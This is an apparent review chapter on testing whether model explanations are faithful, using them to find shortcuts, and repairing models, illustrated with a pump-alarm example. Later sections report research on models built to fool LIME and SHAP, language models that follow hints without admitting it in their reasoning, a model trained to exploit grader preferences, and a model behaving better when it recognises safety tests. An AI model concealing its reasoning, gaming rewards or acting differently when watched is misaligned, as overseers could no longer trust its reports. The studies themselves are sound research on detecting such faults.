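A model's output is dependable only for inputs that resemble its training data. If the team sets vibration to a typical value for a pump with an overheating bearing and a motor drawing too much current, the resulting combination of readings may be unlike any in the records. The fall from 0.90 to 0.35 could then mean that the model relied on the two readings, or only that it gives erratic outputs on unusual inputs. The random pair may not reveal this problem, because replacing the room humidity and oil level still leaves an ordinary combination of readings.

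One precaution is to measure how far each altered input lies from the nearest training record. Another is to take the replacement readings from real pumps that match on all the other sensors. This second method keeps the inputs realistic but slightly changes what the test measures. If the bearing temperature already suggests high vibration, the replacement reading will also be high, and deleting vibration will seem to make little difference.

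Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough solution, ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They delete the top-ranked features from every record, train a new model on what is left, and compare its accuracy with that of a model trained after random deletions. Because the new model is trained on records with deleted readings, such records no longer fall outside its training data. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, though each point on the curve requires a full training run.

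But retraining tests a different model. Suppose a bearing has two temperature sensors and the original model uses only one. If the team removes that sensor's readings and retrains, the new model can learn to use the other sensor without losing accuracy. The removed sensor then looks unimportant even though the original model depended on it. ROAR is therefore better for comparing explanation methods than for checking one alarm, and a plant that bought its model probably can't retrain it.

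How an input is hidden can also affect the explanation. For flood detection from radar images, *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) notes that attributions shift when the settings for covering parts of an image change. A supplier should therefore report which values it used to replace the hidden parts and repeat the test with at least one alternative.

### Plant a known cause

A team can also build a model for which it knows the right explanation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used pictures that each contained a shape and a digit. The researchers trained one model to recognise the shape and another to recognise the digit. Faithful heatmaps of the same picture should therefore highlight different objects for the two models, and the heatmaps in the study did.

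The plant could add an artificial thirty-first channel of random numbers to its records and label a pump as failing whenever that number exceeds a threshold. After training a model on these records, the team first has to check that the model uses the channel, by changing the number and seeing whether the prediction changes. If it does, the explanation should rank the channel first. A harder test makes the label depend on two channels together.

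A method that misses such an obvious cause is unlikely to do better on the real model. Finding the cause shows only that the method works on an easy case, without the correlated sensors that make real attributions difficult. The test also does not measure whether people who see the explanations would notice a planted fault.

### Change the input slightly

An explanation shouldn't change much when the input and the prediction hardly do. Sarpong and Commey give a formal measure, the largest change in the attributions $\phi$ for any input $y$ within a distance $r$ of the original input $x$:

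$$\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\;\|\phi(y)-\phi(x)\|$$

The plant can set $r$ from the measurement error of its sensors. It might generate 100 versions of an alarm within that error, keep those for which the prediction barely changes, and count how often the explanation ranks the same two readings highest. Before that, it should run the explanation method on the unaltered input several times to see how much of the variation comes from random sampling in methods such as LIME.

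Software can easily give stable explanations that aren't faithful to the model, for example by always naming vibration and temperature. An unstable explanation may still be accurate if the model itself behaves differently on either side of a nearby threshold. But an operator can't do much with a message that changes whenever a sensor reading fluctuates slightly.

### Compare methods with one another

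*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes interviews with 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all of them ignored differences in the raw numbers, which LIME and SHAP define differently, and instead compared the top features, their order and their signs.

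The researchers based their measures on these habits. Suppose one method ranks vibration, temperature and motor current highest, in that order, while another ranks vibration, inlet pressure and temperature highest. They share two of their top three features, so their feature agreement is 0.67. Only vibration has the same position in both lists, so their rank agreement is 0.33.

Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to models for tables, text and images. On a model that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On images, LIME and SHAP, which divided each image into regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods that scored individual pixels had one of 0.001. When the researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses described an arbitrary rule for choosing between them,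 such as picking a favourite method, or no way of deciding.

Sarpong and Commey say that much of this disagreement may not be error, because the methods measure different things. One attribution may compare a pump with the average pump, and another with the same pump fresh from servicing. They recommend comparing methods only when both use the same reference point and treat missing features in the same way. If the methods still disagree about inlet pressure, the team can delete it from the input and see what happens to the prediction.

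Agreement between explanation methods is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems, since *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* notes that methods that agree can all be wrong. *GRANITE* (2026) offers a way to find the regions of the input space where explanations agree, which could help a deployer decide when to show a single attribution. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement part of the model's training. That may spare users some confusion, but the agreement is then no longer independent evidence of faithfulness.

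Two models can also have different explanations for the same prediction, and both explanations may be accurate, because the models can reach the same answer in different ways. Across 20 data sets, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made identical predictions, and in 76.8% of cases the models differed in at least one of their top three features. If a person's sex were in the top three for only one model, a fairness audit based on attributions would flag only that model.

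### Manipulated explanations

All these tests assume that nobody designed the model to pass them. In 2020 Slack and colleagues showed how to build a biased model for which LIME and SHAP produce harmless-looking attributions. This works because both methods query the model with artificial inputs. A lender's model could discriminate by race when it receives a real application and use some innocent feature when the input looks artificial. The attributions would then accurately describe how the model treats artificial inputs, which is behaviour no applicant encounters.

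The problem extends beyond these two methods. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey described it as well documented that an attacker can produce almost any attribution map while barely changing the prediction. A deletion test may miss the deception because it also relies on altered inputs.

More realistic replacement values are a partial defence, since they make test inputs harder to tell apart from real ones. It also helps if the supplier doesn't know how the buyer will alter the inputs. But a deployer worried about bias shouldn't rely on attributions to rule it out. Comparing decisions and error rates between groups on unaltered real cases shows how the model treats people, whatever the explanations look like.

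### Self-explanations and the hint test

A self-explanation is text, so it gives no ranking of inputs to delete. Researchers usually plant a cause in the question instead. They ask a language model a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, and pick out the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. They then check whether the reasoning that the model wrote before its answer, often called its chain of thought, credits the hint:

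$$\text{acknowledgement rate}=\frac{\text{switches for which the reasoning credits the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

*CRoS* (2026) uses hints that point to wrong answers on questions the model had answered correctly, so a switch to the hinted answer is probably due to the hint. The questions are open-ended because a model can land on the hinted answer by chance in a multiple-choice test.

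A plant with an AI assistant that diagnoses pump faults could run the same test. Suppose the assistant correctly diagnoses 400 past cases. The team then adds a note to each maintenance log that wrongly blames a loose sensor, and the assistant switches to that diagnosis in 80 cases but mentions the note in only 20 of them. The acknowledgement rate is 25%, with a margin of error of almost 10 percentage points. In the other 60 cases, or 15% of the 400, an engineer reading the explanation would not know that the note had changed the diagnosis.

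The best-known results come from Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which used six kinds of hint, including the user's own opinion and hidden data that contained the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it.

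Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and training type predicted them better than model size. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, though final answers are also shorter and leave out much else. Either way, a deployer that shows users only the final answer hides most of the acknowledgements.

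These percentages depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. In another paper, Young (2026) applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 reasoning texts, and the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026) reports the same problem in a rerun of the Anthropic test at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. When an older Claude model judged DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the rate was close to Anthropic's figure, but a newer Claude model rated the same texts as far more faithful. The rise from 39% in 2025 to nearly 90% for a later DeepSeek model may therefore be partly due to a change of judge.

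The Redwood rerun covered 30 models, and all of them sometimes followed wrong hints. Anthropic had reported that its newer models hardly used hints any more, which would have made the test useless, but in the rerun these models still followed hints often enough to measure. Models acknowledged correct hints less often than wrong ones, by a median of 34 points, or 19 points after the researchers removed questions that the model could sometimes solve without a hint. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints and rarely mentioned them. However, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show only a summary of their newer models' reasoning, and the summary may have left the hint out.

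A model's written reasoning is also less likely to disclose the influence of information the model looked up. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models with clues about a user's preferences, such as the user's political views. Some clues were in the user's message, and others came from a tool, for example in a set of emails. When an answer followed the preference, the reasoning was less likely to state the decision to follow it if the clue had come from a tool. The difference appeared in every model and ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points.

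Telling the models to name the source of all relevant information narrowed the gap in undisclosed influence between the two channels for seven models but widened it for four. The plant should therefore put its misleading note in the maintenance log, where the assistant will find such notes in practice, rather than in the question.

A low rate of acknowledging hints doesn't prove that all the unacknowledged cases are unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) found that many of those explanations counted as faithful under other tests, more than half of them for some models. Letting the models write more raised the acknowledgment rate to as much as 90% in some settings. The paper also showed that a hint can affect the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions it.

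How hard a hint is to use also seems to matter. *LLM CoTs remain monitorable* (2026) tested 11 models and found that they often followed simple hints without saying so, but hardly ever did this with hints that required a calculation. If a model needs to write out its steps to use a piece of information, the steps are likely to reveal it. A note that says "loose sensor" requires no such steps, so a model can easily use it without mentioning it.

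Researchers can also alter the reasoning, by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, and let the model continue to an answer. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on that part of the reasoning. Anthropic researchers tried this on Claude models in 2023 and found that the results varied widely between tasks, so the plant would have to test its assistant on pump diagnoses rather than rely on published averages.

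A perfect score on the hint test needs scrutiny because software around the model can produce it. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proves that its method always scores 100%, but the proof assumes that a helper model correctly recognises whether each explanation credits the hint.

### What a passed test allows a deployer to claim

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, propose that every claim about a model's reasoning should come with a licensing statement. The statement names the exact claim, lists the links in the argument for it, and marks each link as supported, unsupported or assumed. Although they designed it for language models, it works for other explanations too. The plant might claim that the two readings in an alarm message are ones the model's output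 depends on (the results are invented):

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation software responds to what the model learned | Attributions changed when the supplier randomised the weights | Supported |
| The named readings affect the output | Resetting them cleared 60 of 61 randomly chosen alarms; resetting two others usually did not | Supported |
| The altered inputs were realistic | Engineers looked at a few and found them reasonable | Assumed |
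| Sensor error does not change the message | The same two readings came top in 96 of 100 slightly altered versions | Supported |

One link is only assumed, so the claim depends on that assumption, and the plant should state it. The plant can then say with 95% confidence that the message passes the reset test for at least 90% of alarms from pumps like those in the sample. It can't say that any particular message is right. It also can't say that vibration is damaging the pump, because the tests cover only the model.

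Evidence that an explanation is faithful also doesn't show that anyone can use it to catch mistakes. Li and colleagues asked a jury of three language models to check another model's analyses of security flaws in computer code. The jury saw the code, the reasoning and the reference answer, yet it fully matched the human verdict in only 42% of cases. Labelling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. In one case the jury accepted an explanation of a flaw that could not exist, because it misdescribed how the code handled the end of a piece of text. A plant has to test its operators before claiming that they catch more false alarms.

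The licence covers only the model version the team tested. A retrained model can make the same predictions from different readings, so the supplier has to repeat the tests after every update, even if accuracy hasn't changed.

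## Finding faults in a model with explanations

Once an explanation method has passed faithfulness tests, a developer can use it to look for faults in the model. Shortcuts are especially hard to spot because a model that relies on them can still appear accurate. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a model that detects knee arthritis in X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the images.

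Suppose the tag matches the diagnosis in 900 of 1,000 test images, so that tagged knees have arthritis and untagged ones do not. In the other 100 images the tag is misleading (the numbers are invented):

| Test images | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag matches the diagnosis | 900 | 873 | 97% |
| Tag is misleading | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 923 | 92.3% |

The model is 92.3% accurate overall but no better than chance when the tag is misleading. At a new hospital where the tag matched the diagnosis only half the time, accuracy would fall to 73.5%.

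### Check subgroups first

The easiest check does not require explanations. The developer splits the test results by each recorded attribute, such as hospital, scanner or patient age, and looks for groups with unusual accuracy. Splitting by the tag would reveal the fault immediately. With 100 images, the margin of error on the 50% figure is about 10 percentage points, far less than the 47-point gap.

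For the pump alarm, the developer might split the test results by plant, make of pump, make of sensor and season. Unusually good results are also worth checking. If the model catches almost every failure on pumps with old sensors, it may be using the make of sensor. A developer who checks 40 subgroups at the usual 5% significance level should expect about two to look odd by chance, so any suspicious group needs a second test on new data.

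Splitting the results can't help if nobody recorded the tag. It also can't help if the tag matches the diagnosis in every test image, because then there is no group in which the model fails.

### Explain many outputs and group the explanations

An explanation can reveal a shortcut even when the model's output is correct, so the developer should explain a random sample of all outputs, not only the errors. If a shortcut drives 1% of outputs, the developer must sample 299 outputs for a 95% chance of including at least one that the shortcut drove. A single odd explanation is easy to dismiss, so in practice the developer needs thousands of explanations, which is too many to read.

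*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to sort them. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. The paper compares two image classifiers on a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs. Their average precision on horses, which measures how well a model ranks horse photographs above the rest, was nearly the same, at 80.5% and 81.6%.

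Their heatmaps showed that the better model, a neural network, relied on the horse and rider. The other, an older type called a Fisher vector classifier, relied mostly on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. The benchmark had been widely used for years, and apparently nobody had noticed the tags.

To avoid reading heatmaps one by one, the researchers developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. It shrinks each heatmap to a small grid, typically 20 by 20, and links it to the heatmaps most similar to it. Let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 if they are not, let $W$ be the table of these values, and let $D$ be a diagonal table with the number of links each heatmap has. SpRAy then computes the eigenvalues of

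$$L=D-W$$

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups. For example, if heatmap A is linked only to B, and C only to D, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros correspond to the two pairs. Real groups usually overlap a little, so the analyst looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump.

For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy separated the horse photographs into four groups. In one group the model relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two it relied on the tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide photographs in the other. A person still has to look at each group and decide whether what the model relied on makes sense, because SpRAy only groups the photographs.

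SpRAy also exposed a fault in the neural network. The network needed square images, so the researchers had filled the gaps at the edges by repeating the border pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object by hand.

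A developer can group pump alarms in the same way, using the 30 attributions for each alarm instead of a grid of pixels. In most groups, vibration or bearing temperature might have the largest attribution. A group where room humidity has the largest would be worth investigating, since the model may be relying on humidity only because the worst-maintained pumps stand in a damp room.

### Confirm the suspicion by changing the input

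A group of odd explanations only suggests a fault. To confirm it, the developer changes only the suspected feature and reruns the model. Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of a horse photograph, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car as a horse.

A single striking example could be a fluke, so the developer should repeat the change on many inputs. Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study used a measure that works well for this:

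$$\text{spurious score}=\frac{\text{inputs that switch to the class when the feature is added}}{\text{inputs without the feature that the model had put in another class}}$$

The researchers treated a model as relying on the feature if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if it was below 0.1. To test the pump alarm, the developer could take 200 quiet pumps and raise only the humidity reading to the level of the damp room. If 60 of them set off the alarm, the score is 0.3, which is between the two thresholds, but 60 needless alarms would be a serious fault in a plant.

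DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, applied the whole procedure to a medical problem. Several teams had reported models that detected COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. The positive images typically came from one source and the negative images from another, so any difference between the sources matched the diagnosis perfectly, and no subgroup of the test data could have exposed a shortcut.

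DeGrave and colleagues trained models in the same way and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals, where the models lost half their predictive performance. One other explanation they considered for the drop was that the new hospitals had counted patients as positive based on a laboratory test, even when their lungs looked normal. But the drop persisted when the researchers counted only X-rays in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

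The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, the shoulders and the small markers that label the patient's left or right side. A second kind of network was trained to redraw negative X-rays so that they looked positive, and the reverse, as counterfactual explanations. It changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it often added or removed side markers too.

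The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. For the negative image, the model's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. For the positive image, they fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size and calculated

$$p=\frac{r+1}{n+1}$$

where $n$ is the number of random swaps and $r$ is the number that had a larger effect than the markers. The published values of $p$ imply that four random swaps beat the markers on the negative image and none did on the positive one. This is strong evidence for that pair of images, though it doesn't show how often markers decide the result across all patients.

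Testing at another hospital can also miss a shortcut that works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that models could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from new hospitals. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a model can gain accuracy at both by recognising men. Imaging Technology News reported that several hospitals had installed one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, though it was unclear whether anyone used it to treat patients. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was rare or non-existent.

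Newer image generators have made this kind of test easier. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that adds a chosen disease to a real X-ray and leaves the rest of the patient's anatomy largely unchanged. Radiologists judged about 93% of 800 edited images realistic. In four existing models that each look for many diseases at once, adding one disease to an image changed the predictions for all the other diseases tested. Even in the model with the weakest shortcuts, adding a lung mass raised these predictions by 20 to 58 percentile points. The models seem to have learned that diseases often occur together.

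Some of that increase may be legitimate, because the tool often adds more than the user asks for. For most other conditions, radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 35–50% of the images edited to show the condition, and for fluid in the lungs they saw one in 92%. A model that predicted an enlarged heart in those images could have been right.

Real counterexamples avoid this problem. To test whether the pump model relies on old sensors, a developer can look for badly maintained pumps with new sensors at other plants, or fit new sensors to a few old pumps and compare the predictions.

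### Faults that nobody suspects

The researchers in the COVID-19 study had reason to expect a shortcut before they made any heatmaps, but developers usually have no such warning. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several kinds of fault in image classifiers to see which ones heatmaps would reveal. The pump examples in this table are invented.

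| Fault | How it might happen at the plant | What the heatmaps showed in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut in the training data | Most neglected pumps have old sensors | They highlighted the planted background |
| Wrong training labels | Staff record planned stops as failures | They looked much the same as with correct labels |
| Damaged weights | A software error resets part of the network | With some methods, they hardly changed |
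| Unfamiliar input | A sensor starts to report Fahrenheit instead of Celsius | In some cases they looked normal |

The researchers created the shortcut by putting every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The heatmaps clearly highlighted these backgrounds. To see whether people would act on the heatmaps, the researchers asked 54 participants to play quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale.

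With two of the three heatmap methods, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for the one with the shortcut. With the third method, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the image, yet some still recommended the model. They rejected the model with wrong training labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. Users can't detect a shortcut this way while the model's predictions are right.

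The 2022 study made the task more realistic by not telling some participants what to look for. Its 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale. Besides heatmaps, the researchers tested the training images that had most influenced a prediction, and a method called TCAV. To use TCAV, a developer supplies example images of a concept, such as a hospital tag, and the software measures how much the predictions depend on that concept. These were the median ratings:

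| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Heatmaps and TCAV made people somewhat more cautious about the faulty model, but a rating of 3, the middle of the scale, would not stop a launch. Only people who had TCAV and a warning clearly rejected the model. TCAV can test only the concepts someone supplies, so it is best suited to checking a suspicion the developer already has.

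The same study compared heatmaps from sound and faulty models on X-rays and dog photographs. When the hospital tag was in the image, the faulty model's heatmaps highlighted it, but the sound model's heatmaps tended to highlight it too, even though that model ignored the tag. A developer who trusted the sound model's heatmaps would have tried to repair a fault that did not exist. When the shortcut was a blurred background instead of a visible mark, none of the heatmap methods revealed it reliably.

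The pump alarm could have a hidden shortcut of this kind. Suppose the old sensors round temperatures to whole degrees and the new ones don't. A model could identify an old sensor by its rounding, and the attribution would highlight bearing temperature, which is what an engineer hopes to see. A developer could expose the fault by rounding the new sensors' readings and rerunning the model, but only one who had thought of rounding would try it.

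*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this pessimism, arguing that explanations often contain information about an unknown shortcut, but in a form that people can't see. This is consistent with SpRAy finding the padding after people had missed it. Software that compares thousands of explanations may therefore be better at finding faults than a person who looks at a few dozen. But finding the padding was one success on one benchmark, and Lapuschkin and colleagues did not measure how many other faults SpRAy missed.

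A plant can test its own process for finding faults by having someone train a copy of the model with a deliberate shortcut. The debugging team gets this copy and a sound one, without knowing which is which. The sound copy matters because, without it, a team that reports faults in every model would pass the test.

### How data scientists read the charts

Even a clear explanation may not help a developer find a fault if the developer explains away the odd things it shows. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company work with census data in which the researchers had hidden six common problems. Some participants used SHAP to explain a complex model, and the others used an additive model, whose curves they could read directly. On average they noticed 2.5 of the problems, even though the researchers counted any sign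 of confusion or suspicion as noticing. They rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

One of the problems was a common mistake in handling missing data. The researchers had replaced the ages of some high earners with the average, 38, so the model predicted unusually high incomes at that age. The charts showed a spike at 38, but only four of the 11 participants questioned it. One wasn't sure why the spike was there but said "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". Some trusted the tools because they were public and popular.

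The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared the most important. These people had less confidence in the model, but on average they were just as willing as the others to deploy it. About two-thirds of all respondents leaned towards deployment. People with more experience were more reluctant, as were those who read the charts more accurately.

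Only 5.6% of respondents could accurately describe the score axis on the charts for single predictions, even though everyone had a tutorial. People read the additive model's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, which is another point in favour of interpretable models. However, nobody in either part of the study worked without explanations, so the results don't show whether the charts helped or harmed overall.

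Many developers don't use these tools. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, asked 18 practitioners with at least three years' experience to decide whether to deploy or fix a hypothetical image model. The participants had no standard procedure and overlooked certain kinds of failure. Most did not know the research on debugging models, including methods that could have helped them.

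A written procedure could prevent some of these mistakes. For example, before seeing any charts, the pump developer could write down which readings should matter, which would make it harder to invent a reason for a surprise later. Someone other than the developer could then decide whether each surprise needs a test.

### Audits of language models

A language model has no fixed list of inputs to rank, and its faults can be general tendencies, such as flattering the user. Auditors can question the model, search its training data or examine its internal activity. Researchers test these methods by planting a flaw in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it.

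Developers often train language models with a second model that grades their answers, and the grader can have odd preferences. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about a set of such preferences, for example that graders give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model then also began to exploit preferences that it had read about but not been trained to exploit.

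Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three that could examine its weights and training data found the hidden aim, while the fourth, which could only send it messages, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders to find internal signals linked to the suspicious behaviour, but they also searched the training data and questioned the model. The exercise therefore shows the value of access to weights and training data more clearly than that of reading internal activity.

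In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly. A model that hides its sabotage would be a harder test of these audits.

A model's internal activity can also show that a test result is misleading. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. The model often recognised Anthropic's safety tests as tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals for this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, so its good results had depended partly on recognising the tests.

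A plant that buys an AI assistant usually can't run such audits because it has no access to the model's weights. It can still ask the supplier how many deliberately inserted flaws its auditors found and missed, and how often they reported a flaw in a sound model.

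## Repairing and hardening a model with explanations

Suppose tests have confirmed that the pump model relies on room humidity, because the worst-maintained pumps happen to stand in a damp room. A simple repair is to delete the humidity reading and retrain. This takes one training run, and the new model can't use that sensor. But the damp room may also affect other readings, such as the temperature of the pump casing, and the new model can learn the same shortcut from those. Moisture can also corrode bearings, so deleting the reading may remove information about a real cause of failure.

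Other repairs keep the input and change how the model uses it:

| Repair | What the developer does | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or rebalanced data | Adds neglected pumps from dry rooms, or gives more weight to the groups on which the model does worst | Finding or generating the cases | The model memorises a handful of rare cases |
| Removing the input | Deletes the humidity reading and retrains | One training run | Other readings carry the same information |
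| Penalising reliance | Adds a term to the training that punishes sensitivity to humidity | Experts' marks, and a search for the right strength | The marks are wrong, or accuracy falls |
| Retraining the last layer | Freezes the rest of the network and refits its final step on balanced data | A few minutes, plus balanced data | The model already fits the balanced data, so nothing changes |
| Suppressing an internal feature | Finds the direction in the network's internal numbers that encodes humidity, and flattens it | Labelled examples with and without the feature | The same direction also carries useful information |

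### How the repairs compare

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tried most of these repairs on nine small sets of images. In eight of the sets, the training data had 800 images, and only eight of them showed any given rare combination, such as a smiling face with a faint watermark when nearly all smiling faces had a bold one. The researchers measured accuracy separately for each combination of class and shortcut and averaged the results. These are some of the averages, in per cent:

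| Task and shortcut | No repair | Last layer retrained | Worst groups weighted | Feature suppressed | Reliance penalised | New images generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair, gender | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| Cancer, strong link to slide colour | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Cancer, weaker link to slide colour | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
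| Maturity of ovarian follicles, size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

Generating new images worked best on six of the nine sets. The software alters each image just enough to change the model's answer, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If only the watermark changed, the altered image is added to the training data with its original label. With four altered images for each original, the teacher had to make about 4,000 judgements per set. A second model, trained on balanced data, stood in for the human expert, so the results assume a teacher who is almost never wrong and never gets tired. Bender also helped to develop the method. An earlier paper on it, *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), likewise reports that it beat the alternatives on five data sets.

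Retraining the last layer, the simplest repair, worked best on the weaker cancer shortcut, where the generated images made no difference. On the follicles, where it had 93 images per group instead of eight, it came within about a point of the best result. The comparison put this method at a disadvantage because its inventors recommend using data the model has not seen, but Delzer and Bender reused training images, most of which the model already classified perfectly.

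Choosing between repaired models was harder than making them. Developers use validation images to pick the best version, but each rare combination usually had only two. A model that is right half the time will get both images right in a quarter of cases, so a developer who tries 20 such versions will almost certainly find one that looks perfect. The penalty method suffered most because it has many settings, and small changes to them had drastic effects.

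Most of the repairs also require knowing which images contain the shortcut. SpRAy, the software that groups heatmaps, gave usable labels for only five of the nine sets, and even those took a lot of manual work. A plant that logs which pumps stand in which room has a considerable advantage here.

Further training on a small amount of clean data may not be enough to repair a model. In tests from *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026), this fine-tuning only marginally reduced the model's reliance on a planted shortcut. One method that edits internal features reduced that reliance further but made the model less accurate on images both with and without the shortcut.

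### The "right for the right reasons" loss

Training normally adjusts a model to minimise a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty for relying on inputs that an expert has marked as irrelevant:

$$L=\underbrace{-\sum_{n}\sum_{k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}}_{\text{prediction error}}+\underbrace{\lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Bigr)^2}_{\text{wrong reasons}}+\underbrace{\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2}_{\text{large weights}}$$

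In the first term, $y_{nk}$ is 1 if case $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives that class. The term is small when the model gives high probabilities to the right answers.

In the second term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the expert has marked input $d$ as irrelevant in case $n$, and 0 if not. The derivative measures how much the log probabilities would change if that input changed slightly. Squaring it penalizes sensitivity in either direction. Unmarked inputs incur no penalty from this term, and an expert can mark humidity for some pumps but not others. The third term is a standard penalty on large weights $\theta_i$.

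Suppose the log odds of failure rise by 0.5 for each standard deviation of humidity, and the model gives a pump a 0.90 probability of failure. For two classes, the derivative is $0.5\times(1-2\times0.9)=-0.4$, and its square is 0.16. If the pump does fail, the prediction error is $-\ln 0.9\approx0.11$. With $\lambda_1=1$, the two terms are similar in size, and halving the model's sensitivity to humidity would cut the penalty to 0.04.

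The penalty fails at a probability of 0.50, where the pump alarm goes off, because the two classes' derivatives cancel and the penalty is zero. Penalising the derivative of the log odds avoids this. Any gradient penalty also acts only at the training cases. If all the training rooms are either dry or damp, the model's output can be flat around each level and still jump between them.

The developer can't choose $\lambda_1$ by accuracy on ordinary validation data, because the shortcut works there too. Ross and colleagues recommend raising it until the first two terms are roughly equal. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten did little harm, but a far larger penalty outweighed the prediction error so heavily that the model did no better than guessing.

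One test of the loss used handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The shade of the patch corresponded to the digit in the training data but was random in the test data. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test. When the patches were marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as for a network trained on digits without patches.

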